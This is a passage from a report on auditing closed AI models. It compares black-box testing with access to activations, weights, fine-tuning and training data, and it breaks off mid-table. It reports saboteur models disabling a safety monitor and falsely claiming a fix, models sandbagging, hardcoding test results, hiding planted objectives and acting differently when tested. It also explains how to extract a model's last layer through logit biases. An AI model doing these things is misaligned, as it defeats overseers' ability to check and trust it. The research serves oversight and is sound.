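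Without log-probabilities, an outsider has to estimate a probability by sampling many times, and providers now restrict the sampling settings too. GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values for temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, or for top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts such settings but ignores them, according to a blog post by Schmalbach that cites Google's migration guide, so a researcher may not notice that they have no effect. One user wrote in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that OpenAI had fixed top_p at 0.98 for earlier GPT-5 models. In the earlier example, a dangerous one-token reply has probability 0.001. If the model refuses the rest of the time, a top_p of 0.98 would always exclude the dangerous reply, and no number of samples would reveal it. Customers would never see it either, but the auditor would learn nothing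 about how the model behaves under other settings.

Fine-tuning was the deepest access that ordinary customers had. OpenAI closed it to new organisations in May 2026, and in July closed it to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. Tessl, a software company, noted after the May announcement that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud service and Claude through Amazon's.

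### How outputs can reveal a model's width

Log-probabilities reveal some of a model's structure. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used them to recover the last layer's weights from two OpenAI models. Providers have since changed the APIs that made this cheap, but the mathematics still applies to any model with the same kind of last layer.

Let h be the activation after the last layer, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Let W be the table that turns h into logits, with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Then the logits are

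z = Wh

A toy model might have a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose rows in the output matrix W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the final hidden state h is (2, 5), the logits are 2, 5 and 7. For every prompt, the third logit is the sum of the first two. Someone who sees only the logits can spot this and infer that two numbers generate all three.

The same holds for a large model. Place the logit vectors from n prompts side by side as the columns of a table Z, and the matching activations as the columns of a table H:

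Z = WH

The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of Z cannot exceed the width d, because every column is built from d numbers. If the width is 8,192 and the vocabulary is 100,000, each logit vector has 100,000 entries. The first 8,192 vectors will almost always be independent, but the 8,193rd will be a weighted sum of them. An outsider can therefore add prompts until the rank stops rising, and the final rank is the width.

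Rounding errors blur the result, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the singular values. On the open-weight model LLaMA 65B, their estimate was within 2 of the true width of 8,192. On GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and further checks showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

No commercial API they knew of returned whole logit vectors. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside the model's own favourite, token r. If y is a reported log-probability, then

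zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

The term that separates logits from log-probabilities is the same for both tokens, so subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels it. If B is 20 and adding it puts token i 5 above the favourite, its logit was originally 15 below. At four tokens per request, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests per prompt, and recovering the whole last table of a model with a width of 8,192 takes about 205 million requests. Finding only the width takes about 17 million, since slightly more than 8,192 of the tokens are enough.

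The attack revealed the widths of two small OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for about $1 and $2 respectively. Extracting their complete last tables cost $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the last tables of these two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them.

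They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other measures, they proposed refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. Their best version without log-probabilities searches for the biases at which the model outputs a different token. It takes about 3.7 requests per logit instead of about 0.25, and still needs the bias setting. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues still listed this kind of leak among the risks of giving evaluators log-probabilities. That risk may be why the newest models don't return log-probabilities, but neither OpenAI's changelog nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason.

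### Why the route ends at the last layer

Only the product of W and h affects the output. For any table G of d by d numbers that has an inverse,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

For any invertible matrix G, a model with the table WG and the activation G⁻¹h would give exactly the same logits as one with W and h, so the attack recovers W only up to an unknown G. At a width of 8,192, G has about 67 million unknown entries. The structure of a transformer could in principle cut the number of unknowns roughly in half, but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do this.

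For some purposes the unknown G does not matter. Anyone who has WG and a full logit vector can solve for G⁻¹h, which is the last activation in different coordinates. A linear probe can work just as well there, because

w·h = (Gᵀw)·(G⁻¹h)

Full logits are therefore roughly equivalent to read access to the last layer. At four logits per request, however, recovering a single activation would take about 2,000 requests. The last layer may also be a poor place to look. In the Anthropic experiment with the planted motive, the later of the two layers already revealed less than the earlier one.

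The earlier layers stay hidden because the rank argument depends on the last step being a single multiplication. Attention, normalisation and the MLPs are not linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them. The last table is also a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%.

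### Testing behaviour and asking the model

Outsiders have to infer what the other 99.6% does, usually by testing the model's behaviour. If a failure occurs with probability p on each test, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 tests and 5% after 3,000. So 3,000 clean results are decent evidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, but only on prompts like the ones tested. A product that handles a million such prompts daily could still fail close to a thousand times a day.

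Testing the public product adds problems. Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits may keep evaluators from running enough tests, and that safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that prompt, but the model may still have the ability. OpenAI also checks some of GPT-6 Astra's agent work for misalignment, and these checks can stop a conversation for review. A researcher trying to provoke bad behaviour might well trigger them.

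Behavioural tests are most misleading when the model can tell that it is being tested. With Mythos Preview, the signs that it could tell were mostly in the activations, and the model behaved somewhat worse when Anthropic's staff suppressed those signs. An outsider running the same tests would have seen only the better behaviour, and would usually have found no reason in the transcript to doubt it.

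Asking the model about itself is easy and can suggest what to test. If a model says it rejects loan applications because of missing documents, a researcher can add the documents and see whether the answer changes. The explanation is useful because the researcher can check it against the model's behaviour. Researchers can rarely do this for questions about honesty or intent. In Dingeto's experiment, the models concealed knowledge in their replies that was still detectable in their activations.

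### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is more informative than an explanation written afterwards because the model produces it before answering and uses it to reach the answer. Charnock and colleagues note that it can help evaluators tell a refusal, or an apparently poor performance, from a real limit on ability, and that it can expose dangerous reasoning. If a model writes that it will fail a test on purpose, evaluators learn something they could not learn from its score alone.

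A clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence, because the model may not write down everything that influences it. API customers also see only a summary of the chain of thought. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but customers cannot check this. Even a summarizer that reliably preserves the main argument could drop a passing remark that the task looks like a test, which may be the most important sentence for a safety researcher.

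Open-weight models let users see the full reasoning rather than a summary. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now.

### Using an open-weight model as a stand-in

A researcher who can't access a closed model's internals can study an open model and hope the findings carry over. This has worked for attacks, such as the gradient-based ones mentioned earlier, where researchers could confirm the result by sending the text to GPT-4 and Claude 2.

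Findings about internals are harder to transfer, and this can be true even between two models from one company. In the rhyme experiment, replacing an activation worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 but not in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers could investigate further because they had access to the internals of both. An outsider who had found the effect in an open-weight model could not have tested it on Opus 4.6.

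An open-weight model is most useful as a stand-in for a closed one when the finding predicts something about outputs. If a feature in the open-weight model makes it agree with users who claim expertise, a researcher can test whether the closed model does the same. A positive result confirms that the models share the behaviour, but the closed model may produce it by a different mechanism. A probe or steering vector made for the stand-in would not work on the closed model, because the two models' activations use different coordinates and often have different widths.

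### The case for working from outside

Controlled comparisons of audits with and without access to internals have had mixed results, and black-box work has advantages, mainly that it needs little permission. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post for the secure-computing company Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) argue for deeper access but acknowledge that anyone who wants to audit a model can use its API. The developer does not have to approve the research question or select the researchers, and a critic can start on the day a model is released.

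Testing through an API also covers the product people actually use. Safeguards can hinder an evaluator who wants to measure a model's abilities, but they belong in a test of whether a customer can get dangerous help from the product. A study of the weights alone would miss a badly configured filter. Because the methods need only text, many groups can repeat a test, vary the prompts, and run it on competing products whose internals have nothing in common.

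Repeating a test depends on the model staying available. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires most models, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026. Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models that still returned log-probabilities, is riskier for researchers. Since 1 December, Google has automatically sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, so a researcher who reruns an old test script may get results from a different model without noticing.

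## Experiments comparing audits with and without access to internals

To measure how much access helps, researchers need models with known flaws, and they usually make these models themselves. In an exercise called an auditing game, one group trains a hidden flaw into a model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. Some auditors get only a chat interface, while others also get activations, weights or training data, and the researchers compare how often each approach succeeds.

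### A model with a hidden objective

Most later work builds on the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model that secretly tries to exploit errors in the reward model, a second network that scores a language model's answers during training. The training text included invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to find the motive behind the odd habits. The model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined at different layers is a version of this one, based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

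*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) recounts that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in an earlier auditing game. This is weak evidence that access to internals helps, because according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in that earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. An auditor with the data can search it for an odd habit and come across the invented study. Outsiders studying a closed model have neither its data nor its internals, and they cannot learn from this game how much either would help alone.

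A later version of the experiment shows how easily access to internals can be confused with access to training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. Both autoencoders read the model's activations, so the difference probably came from what the successful one had learned from the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a tool may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

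They therefore tested whether activations could reveal the motive without the training data. Their auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use a natural language autoencoder trained on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents with this tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the reply, and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward-model bias.

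This is better evidence that internals add something, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Agents that could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did well without the autoencoder and gained nothing from it. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit to the motive. The size of the gain also depends on the scoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought that the earlier rubric undervalued evidence from internals, so they added a clause to credit it. The change may well make the scoring fairer, but a stricter reader would probably count fewer successes.

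### Testing many planted behaviours

A single planted flaw may happen to suit one tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different behaviours, including flattery, invented citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into the models in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess. All 56 started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was correct.

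With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used no internals:

- text completion, where the model continues raw text outside any chat format (58.0%)
- user sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%)
- prefilling, where the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues (51.6%)

For these results, a helper model generated many varied prompts for each technique. When the agent used the same techniques without the helper, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with plain chat. The agent had the same access to the audited model both times, so the whole improvement came from the helper.

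Tools that used internals raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. On models trained with documents and the weaker concealment training, the five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On models trained with conversations and the weaker concealment training, their average was about the same as for plain chat. On models with the stronger concealment training, it was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower. The worst tool, which steered models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Steering often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

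In some cases, the best tool without access to internals worked at least as well as the tools with it. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either prefilling or text completion, neither of which needs access to internals. Another group gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic. None of the internals-based tools helped the agent find this, but user sampling did, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the models treated employees of other companies.

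The agent also failed to use good evidence. When it audited models that cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of such tools, so their comparison may understate how much access to internals would help a stronger auditor. They also did not penalize wrong guesses, though a developer would soon stop listening to an auditor whose suspicions were mostly wrong.

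*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared auditing techniques with and without access to internals on models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but said that it had no information about the user's gender. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third gave hints about a secret word. When auditors asked directly about the gender or the encoded instruction, prefilling and user sampling let them recover it more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use what it knew, both internal methods clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. No technique did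 well on direct questions about the secret word.

These results support black-box auditing, but not necessarily auditing through the interfaces that companies sell. Cywiński and colleagues count as black-box any technique that only feeds in tokens and samples new ones, and they note that completing a half-written user message is not a standard option. A developer could let auditors do this without exposing activations, but an ordinary customer may not be able to.

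### Finding models that hide their abilities

A model is sandbagging if it conceals what it can do, for instance by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. From the outside, such a model looks much like one that lacks the ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The first team had trained both to imitate a much smaller model, so their mistakes looked natural. Two of the three harmless models had odd habits meant to attract suspicion.

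The auditors had the weights of all five models. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, but could not use gradients or train the models. For the next 80, they could also fine-tune them. To win, they had to rate the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for each harmless model.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate without fine-tuning | Estimate with fine-tuning |
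|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would give an average of 2.5 correct classifications per phase. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

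The auditors relied mostly on transcripts and prompts. Their deception probes pointed to Cedar, with raised scores across many tests, but the auditors did not trust the probes because they also reacted to double negatives. The auditors could not tell whether the probes had learned to detect deception or something else, so they had no good way to validate the useful evidence in the activations. Auditors of a real model would have the same difficulty, and nobody could tell them the right answer afterwards.

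Fine-tuning worked better. The auditors trained models on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. They expected that one example would teach a weak model little but might be enough to make a sandbagging model use its full ability. Cedar's scores rose sharply. The auditors did not have time to train Yew this way or to try the method on the hacking tasks, where it would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points, according to a later analysis. Some harmless models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, so the auditors continued to suspect it. Training on an example therefore reliably brought out hidden abilities, but it was weaker evidence that a model had been hiding them.

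A developer could let auditors fine-tune a model without showing them its activations, through a service like the one OpenAI is closing. For this kind of flaw, fine-tuning access might help auditors more than access to activations.

The rules also affected how useful internals appeared. The weights might have helped the auditors work out which public model each of the five came from, which would have made Yew seem much less suspicious, but the auditors were not allowed to do this. The builders were not allowed to train their models to defeat probes, which Taylor and colleagues say earlier work has shown to be possible. With only five models and one team of auditors in the main game, the score is weak evidence of how often either kind of audit would succeed.

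### What auditors can find from behaviour alone

If a model does not try to hide a flaw, auditors may not need internals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one of Anthropic's regular human auditors then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's summary flagged only one saboteur, and he found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. In one transcript, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

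The audit used only behaviour and written reasoning, but nobody had trained these models to conceal the sabotage. The human auditor could also read raw reasoning, which customers of closed models cannot. This mattered in a test where an employee pressed a saboteur model to release another model without permission. The saboteur refused, but in its reasoning it had considered that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for later sabotage. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

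One of Anthropic's earlier auditing agents, which only held conversations with the model under test, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Such methods can miss narrower flaws entirely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that secretly favour one party. Five black-box techniques failed to find the loyalty at any of three levels of prior knowledge, even when the auditors knew the condition that activates it. Automated conversations also failed to distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones. These results do not show that an auditor with access to the activations would have succeeded.

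Queries alone can be nearly sufficient for auditing models much simpler than language models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. For two unflawed neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights. Astra's descriptions then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. The models take 25 clinical variables, so an auditor can vary each one and see what changes. An auditor can't cover a language model's possible inputs this way. Astra also reported many problems besides the planted ones, and 60% of those that Liu and Yang could check were not confirmed. A script written with knowledge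 of the kinds of flaw to expect found all 24 planted flaws.

### When the model knows it is being tested

The planted-flaw experiments provide only modest support for giving auditors access to activations. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a stronger reason to do so, because more black-box tests do not help if the model recognises those too.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, makes this case in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The paper's evidence comes from several experiments that needed quite different kinds of access.

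| Experiment | What the researchers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 | Raw chain of thought, and the ability to change it | Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it |
| Reading Claude Mythos Preview | Activations and a tool to interpret them | The model stated its awareness of a test in 0.8% of turns; another 6.5% showed it only in the activations |
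| Reading Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test | Activations and a natural language autoencoder | Signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts, none of them stated |
| Steering Mythos Preview | Control of activations at every layer | Moderately more misaligned behaviour |

The o3 experiment, from a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI, most directly shows that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. It measured how often the model took covert actions, which are roughly things it does secretly against the rules. Removing the model's reasoning about tests nearly doubled the rate of covert actions, and inserting such reasoning cut the rate by about a quarter. These changes are not directly comparable because the two starting rates differ a good deal. Apollo uses this result to argue for white-box access, but the experiment involved no activations. To run it, an evaluator would need the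 model's raw reasoning and an interface that lets the model continue from an edited version. Standard APIs do not provide this access, but it would reveal much less about the model's workings than activations would.

Editing the reasoning can only remove suspicions the model has written down, so researchers need the activations for the rest. In the Mythos Preview tests, Anthropic took the activation just before each of the model's turns and used the descriptive half of a natural language autoencoder to put it into words. In one test, a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium through a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation. The description of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

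Anthropic ran the same check on about 2,700 turns of real internal coding work and found signs of unstated awareness in only seven (roughly 0.3%), so the autoencoder does not describe everything as a test. It may still produce more false alarms on dramatic requests, which are rare in ordinary coding work. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions. In the tests, 83% of turns showed no sign of awareness in either the model's own words or the descriptions of its activations. Apollo argues that evaluators should always assume that awareness is present and affects the results, a cautious rule that goes beyond what these measurements show.

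The 16% figure comes from a single test, which checks whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. For real conversations it was under 1%. These numbers are not comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at 50 random points in each response and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any one of them mentioned a test. With this rule, even rare errors add up. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, the rule would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts:

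1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The autoencoder can also miss real cases of awareness. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, it detected awareness less often than Claude stated it, probably because few of the 50 points fell near the statement.

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven tests. They conclude that the measure can be used to rank tests but not to determine how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. They also suggest, but did not test, the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. Any customer could do that, but a deceptive model might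 lie, and an honest one might work out the answer only when asked.

The rewriting experiment suggests that internals could also help in choosing tests. Anyone can write more realistic prompts, but without internals it is hard to tell whether they reduce evaluation awareness. A developer or trusted evaluator with access to the activations could select the tests that the model is least likely to recognise, and others could then run them through an API. The selection would have to be repeated for each new model. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 still had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always state.

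In the steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three directions related to being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, it also suppressed unrelated directions, such as one separating sentences about trains arriving from sentences about trains leaving. The largest effect was on the model's willingness to help users with harmful requests. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, which are closer to Apollo's main concern, were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally.

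It is somewhat unclear what the steering changed. A direction for being monitored might also represent general caution, in which case suppressing it would make a model more compliant whether or not it suspected a test. The results with unrelated directions show that the effect does not come from disturbing the activations in general, but they do not rule out the caution explanation.

Apollo asks for access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. Where a developer steers its own models to reduce evaluation awareness, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. This request seems especially well founded, because if the developer thinks its ordinary tests may be misleading without steering, an outsider who can run only those tests has evidence that the developer itself considers incomplete. Apollo also claims that training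 hides things less easily in activations than in outputs. This is plausible but depends on how developers train, since a developer that trained its model against a particular detector could teach the model to evade it.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary flaws?

Planted flaws may be easier to find in a model's activations than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on examples involving the secret, and methods that used internals worked unrealistically well. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage shrank. They expect secrets acquired over a long and varied training process to be more spread out and harder to find.

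The way a flaw is planted can also favour black-box tools. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on Sheshadri and colleagues' models trained with documents, but helped far less on those trained with conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may complete a prompt with similar text. If nobody had described the flaw in writing, the model would have no such text to reproduce.

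Other planted flaws may be unusually hard to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that decided on its own to fail a test might reveal the plan in its chain of thought. But it might also resist fine-tuning better than a model trained only to hide its abilities until given a password. The experiments therefore do not measure how often either kind of audit would succeed on a real model, and they probably do not rank the tools reliably either.

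Auditors in these games also know there is probably something to find. Suppose a test catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half the models are flawed, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one model in a hundred is flawed, about 8% are. Auditors of ordinary models also do not know what kind of flaw to expect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that existing detectors work only if the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, and that they usually need labelled examples of it. Its method is designed to avoid these requirements by looking for signs of a hidden behaviour in a model's activations on ordinary prompts.

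In a few cases, internals helped with flaws that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. A natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Anthropic's staff to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, Mythos Preview used macros despite instructions not to, and added a line to its script stating that it had not used them. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whatever system would grade the work, although the model had written nothing about grading.

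In both cases the misbehaviour was visible in the output, and the activations helped explain it. Anthropic did not test whether the thoughts about grading caused the false line in the script. It confirmed the explanation for the foreign-language answers by finding the faulty examples in its training data, which an outsider with only the activations could not have done.

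## How far data and compute can replace access

A developer that refuses to share activations may still allow more queries, and an auditor can often buy more computing power. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argued that auditors should get at least black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) measures what access beyond that adds, and how far data or compute can replace it.

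### A grid of three resources

Goyal and colleagues simulated the auditor with a probe, here a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor may see and gives a verdict. They varied the probe's access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the probe sees only the model's bare output. Higher levels add the model's raw score or log-probabilities, then the activations of its hidden layers, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the number of parameters in the probe. They trained probes for every combination of the three, tested them on new cases, and repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices.

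A level curve joins combinations of data and access that score equally well. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, lie detectors trained on text and log-probabilities from 3,000 transcripts had an average AUROC of 0.932. Detectors trained on only 100 transcripts, but with activations from one hidden layer as well, averaged 0.930. The two combinations are on nearly the same level curve, so 2,900 extra transcripts made up for the missing activations. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the first combination scored 0.884 and the second 0.983, and no amount of data in the experiment closed the gap.

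Drawing these curves requires every level of access, plus the correct answers for training and scoring the probes. For a closed model, only the developer has all of this. An outsider would have to estimate the exchange rate from other models, and it can differ a lot between models, as it does between Gemma and Qwen. The published contour plots somewhat overstate performance because they show the best of the 64 runs on the test cases, and a real auditor would not know which run was best. For lie detection from Mistral's text alone, the best run with one probe size scored 0.806, while the average run scored 0.777. The lie-detection figures below are averages.

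### Fairness, where asking more is enough

The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each and adjusted the training to produce a wide range of gaps. The probes had to estimate each gap using 4 to 100 queries.

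More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is what one would expect, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. The auditor's main problem is sampling error. If the auditor simply compares approval rates p₁ and p₂ after m queries per group, the standard error is

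SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/m + p₂(1 − p₂)/m )

When two groups' rates are both near one half, 50 queries per group estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 0.10, and 5,000 per group reduce it to 0.01. An auditor who can send enough queries therefore doesn't need a probe or activations to measure the difference, provided that the queries resemble the people the model will judge. mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), written by a working auditor of algorithms, describes using all the available records of how a system treated real people. The post argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. A developer would still need to locate the problem to fix it.

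Querying a model more becomes impractical when the event is very rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. At the lower end, an auditor would need about a billion queries to see one. The paper instead estimates these probabilities from last-layer activations, so access replaces data, the reverse of the Gemma case. One method it describes splits each activation into a part that points towards the rare token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. This produces 100 million combinations from 10,000 recorded activations, but it requires assuming that the two parts are independent.

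### Detecting substituted answers

Fairness estimates from queries also assume that the developer reports the model's real answer to each query. A bank whose model rejects an applicant could instead send the auditor the approval the model gave to a similar applicant. In the second task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers and tested whether a probe could detect that a reported response belonged to a different input.

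When the probe saw only the yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 (chance), however much data or compute it had. Any application could be approved, so the auditor could not spot a mismatched prediction without already knowing what the model decides. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The resulting average was only about 0.69, though it includes probes trained on very little data. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details that later layers discard, which makes it easier to see, for example, that the activations came from a 40-year-old's application when the auditor asked about a 60-year-old. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

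An auditor must look deeper into the model to catch a developer who cheats more carefully. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the simulated developer substituted a similar input that had the opposite answer and about the same confidence. Without the matching on confidence, the substitutes had raw scores close to zero, and the auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the raw score alone. The experiment did not include a developer who fabricates activations to fit the query, as a more skilful cheat might. Activations are good evidence only if the auditor can tell that they came from the deployed model.

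The probes also judged each response separately, so the score of 0.50 means that a single bare answer contains no evidence of substitution. A black-box auditor could repeat a query, or send several nearly identical ones, and look for contradictions. This may work better, unless the developer substitutes consistently.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers that these models produced. Some prompts instructed the model to answer truthfully, and others to deceive. For example, when instructed to deceive someone about whether Bishkek is a city, Llama 3.3 70B answered that it is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise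 gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probes. The hidden layer is the one 97% of the way through the model.

| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and log-probabilities, 3,000 | With one hidden layer, 100 | With one hidden layer, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
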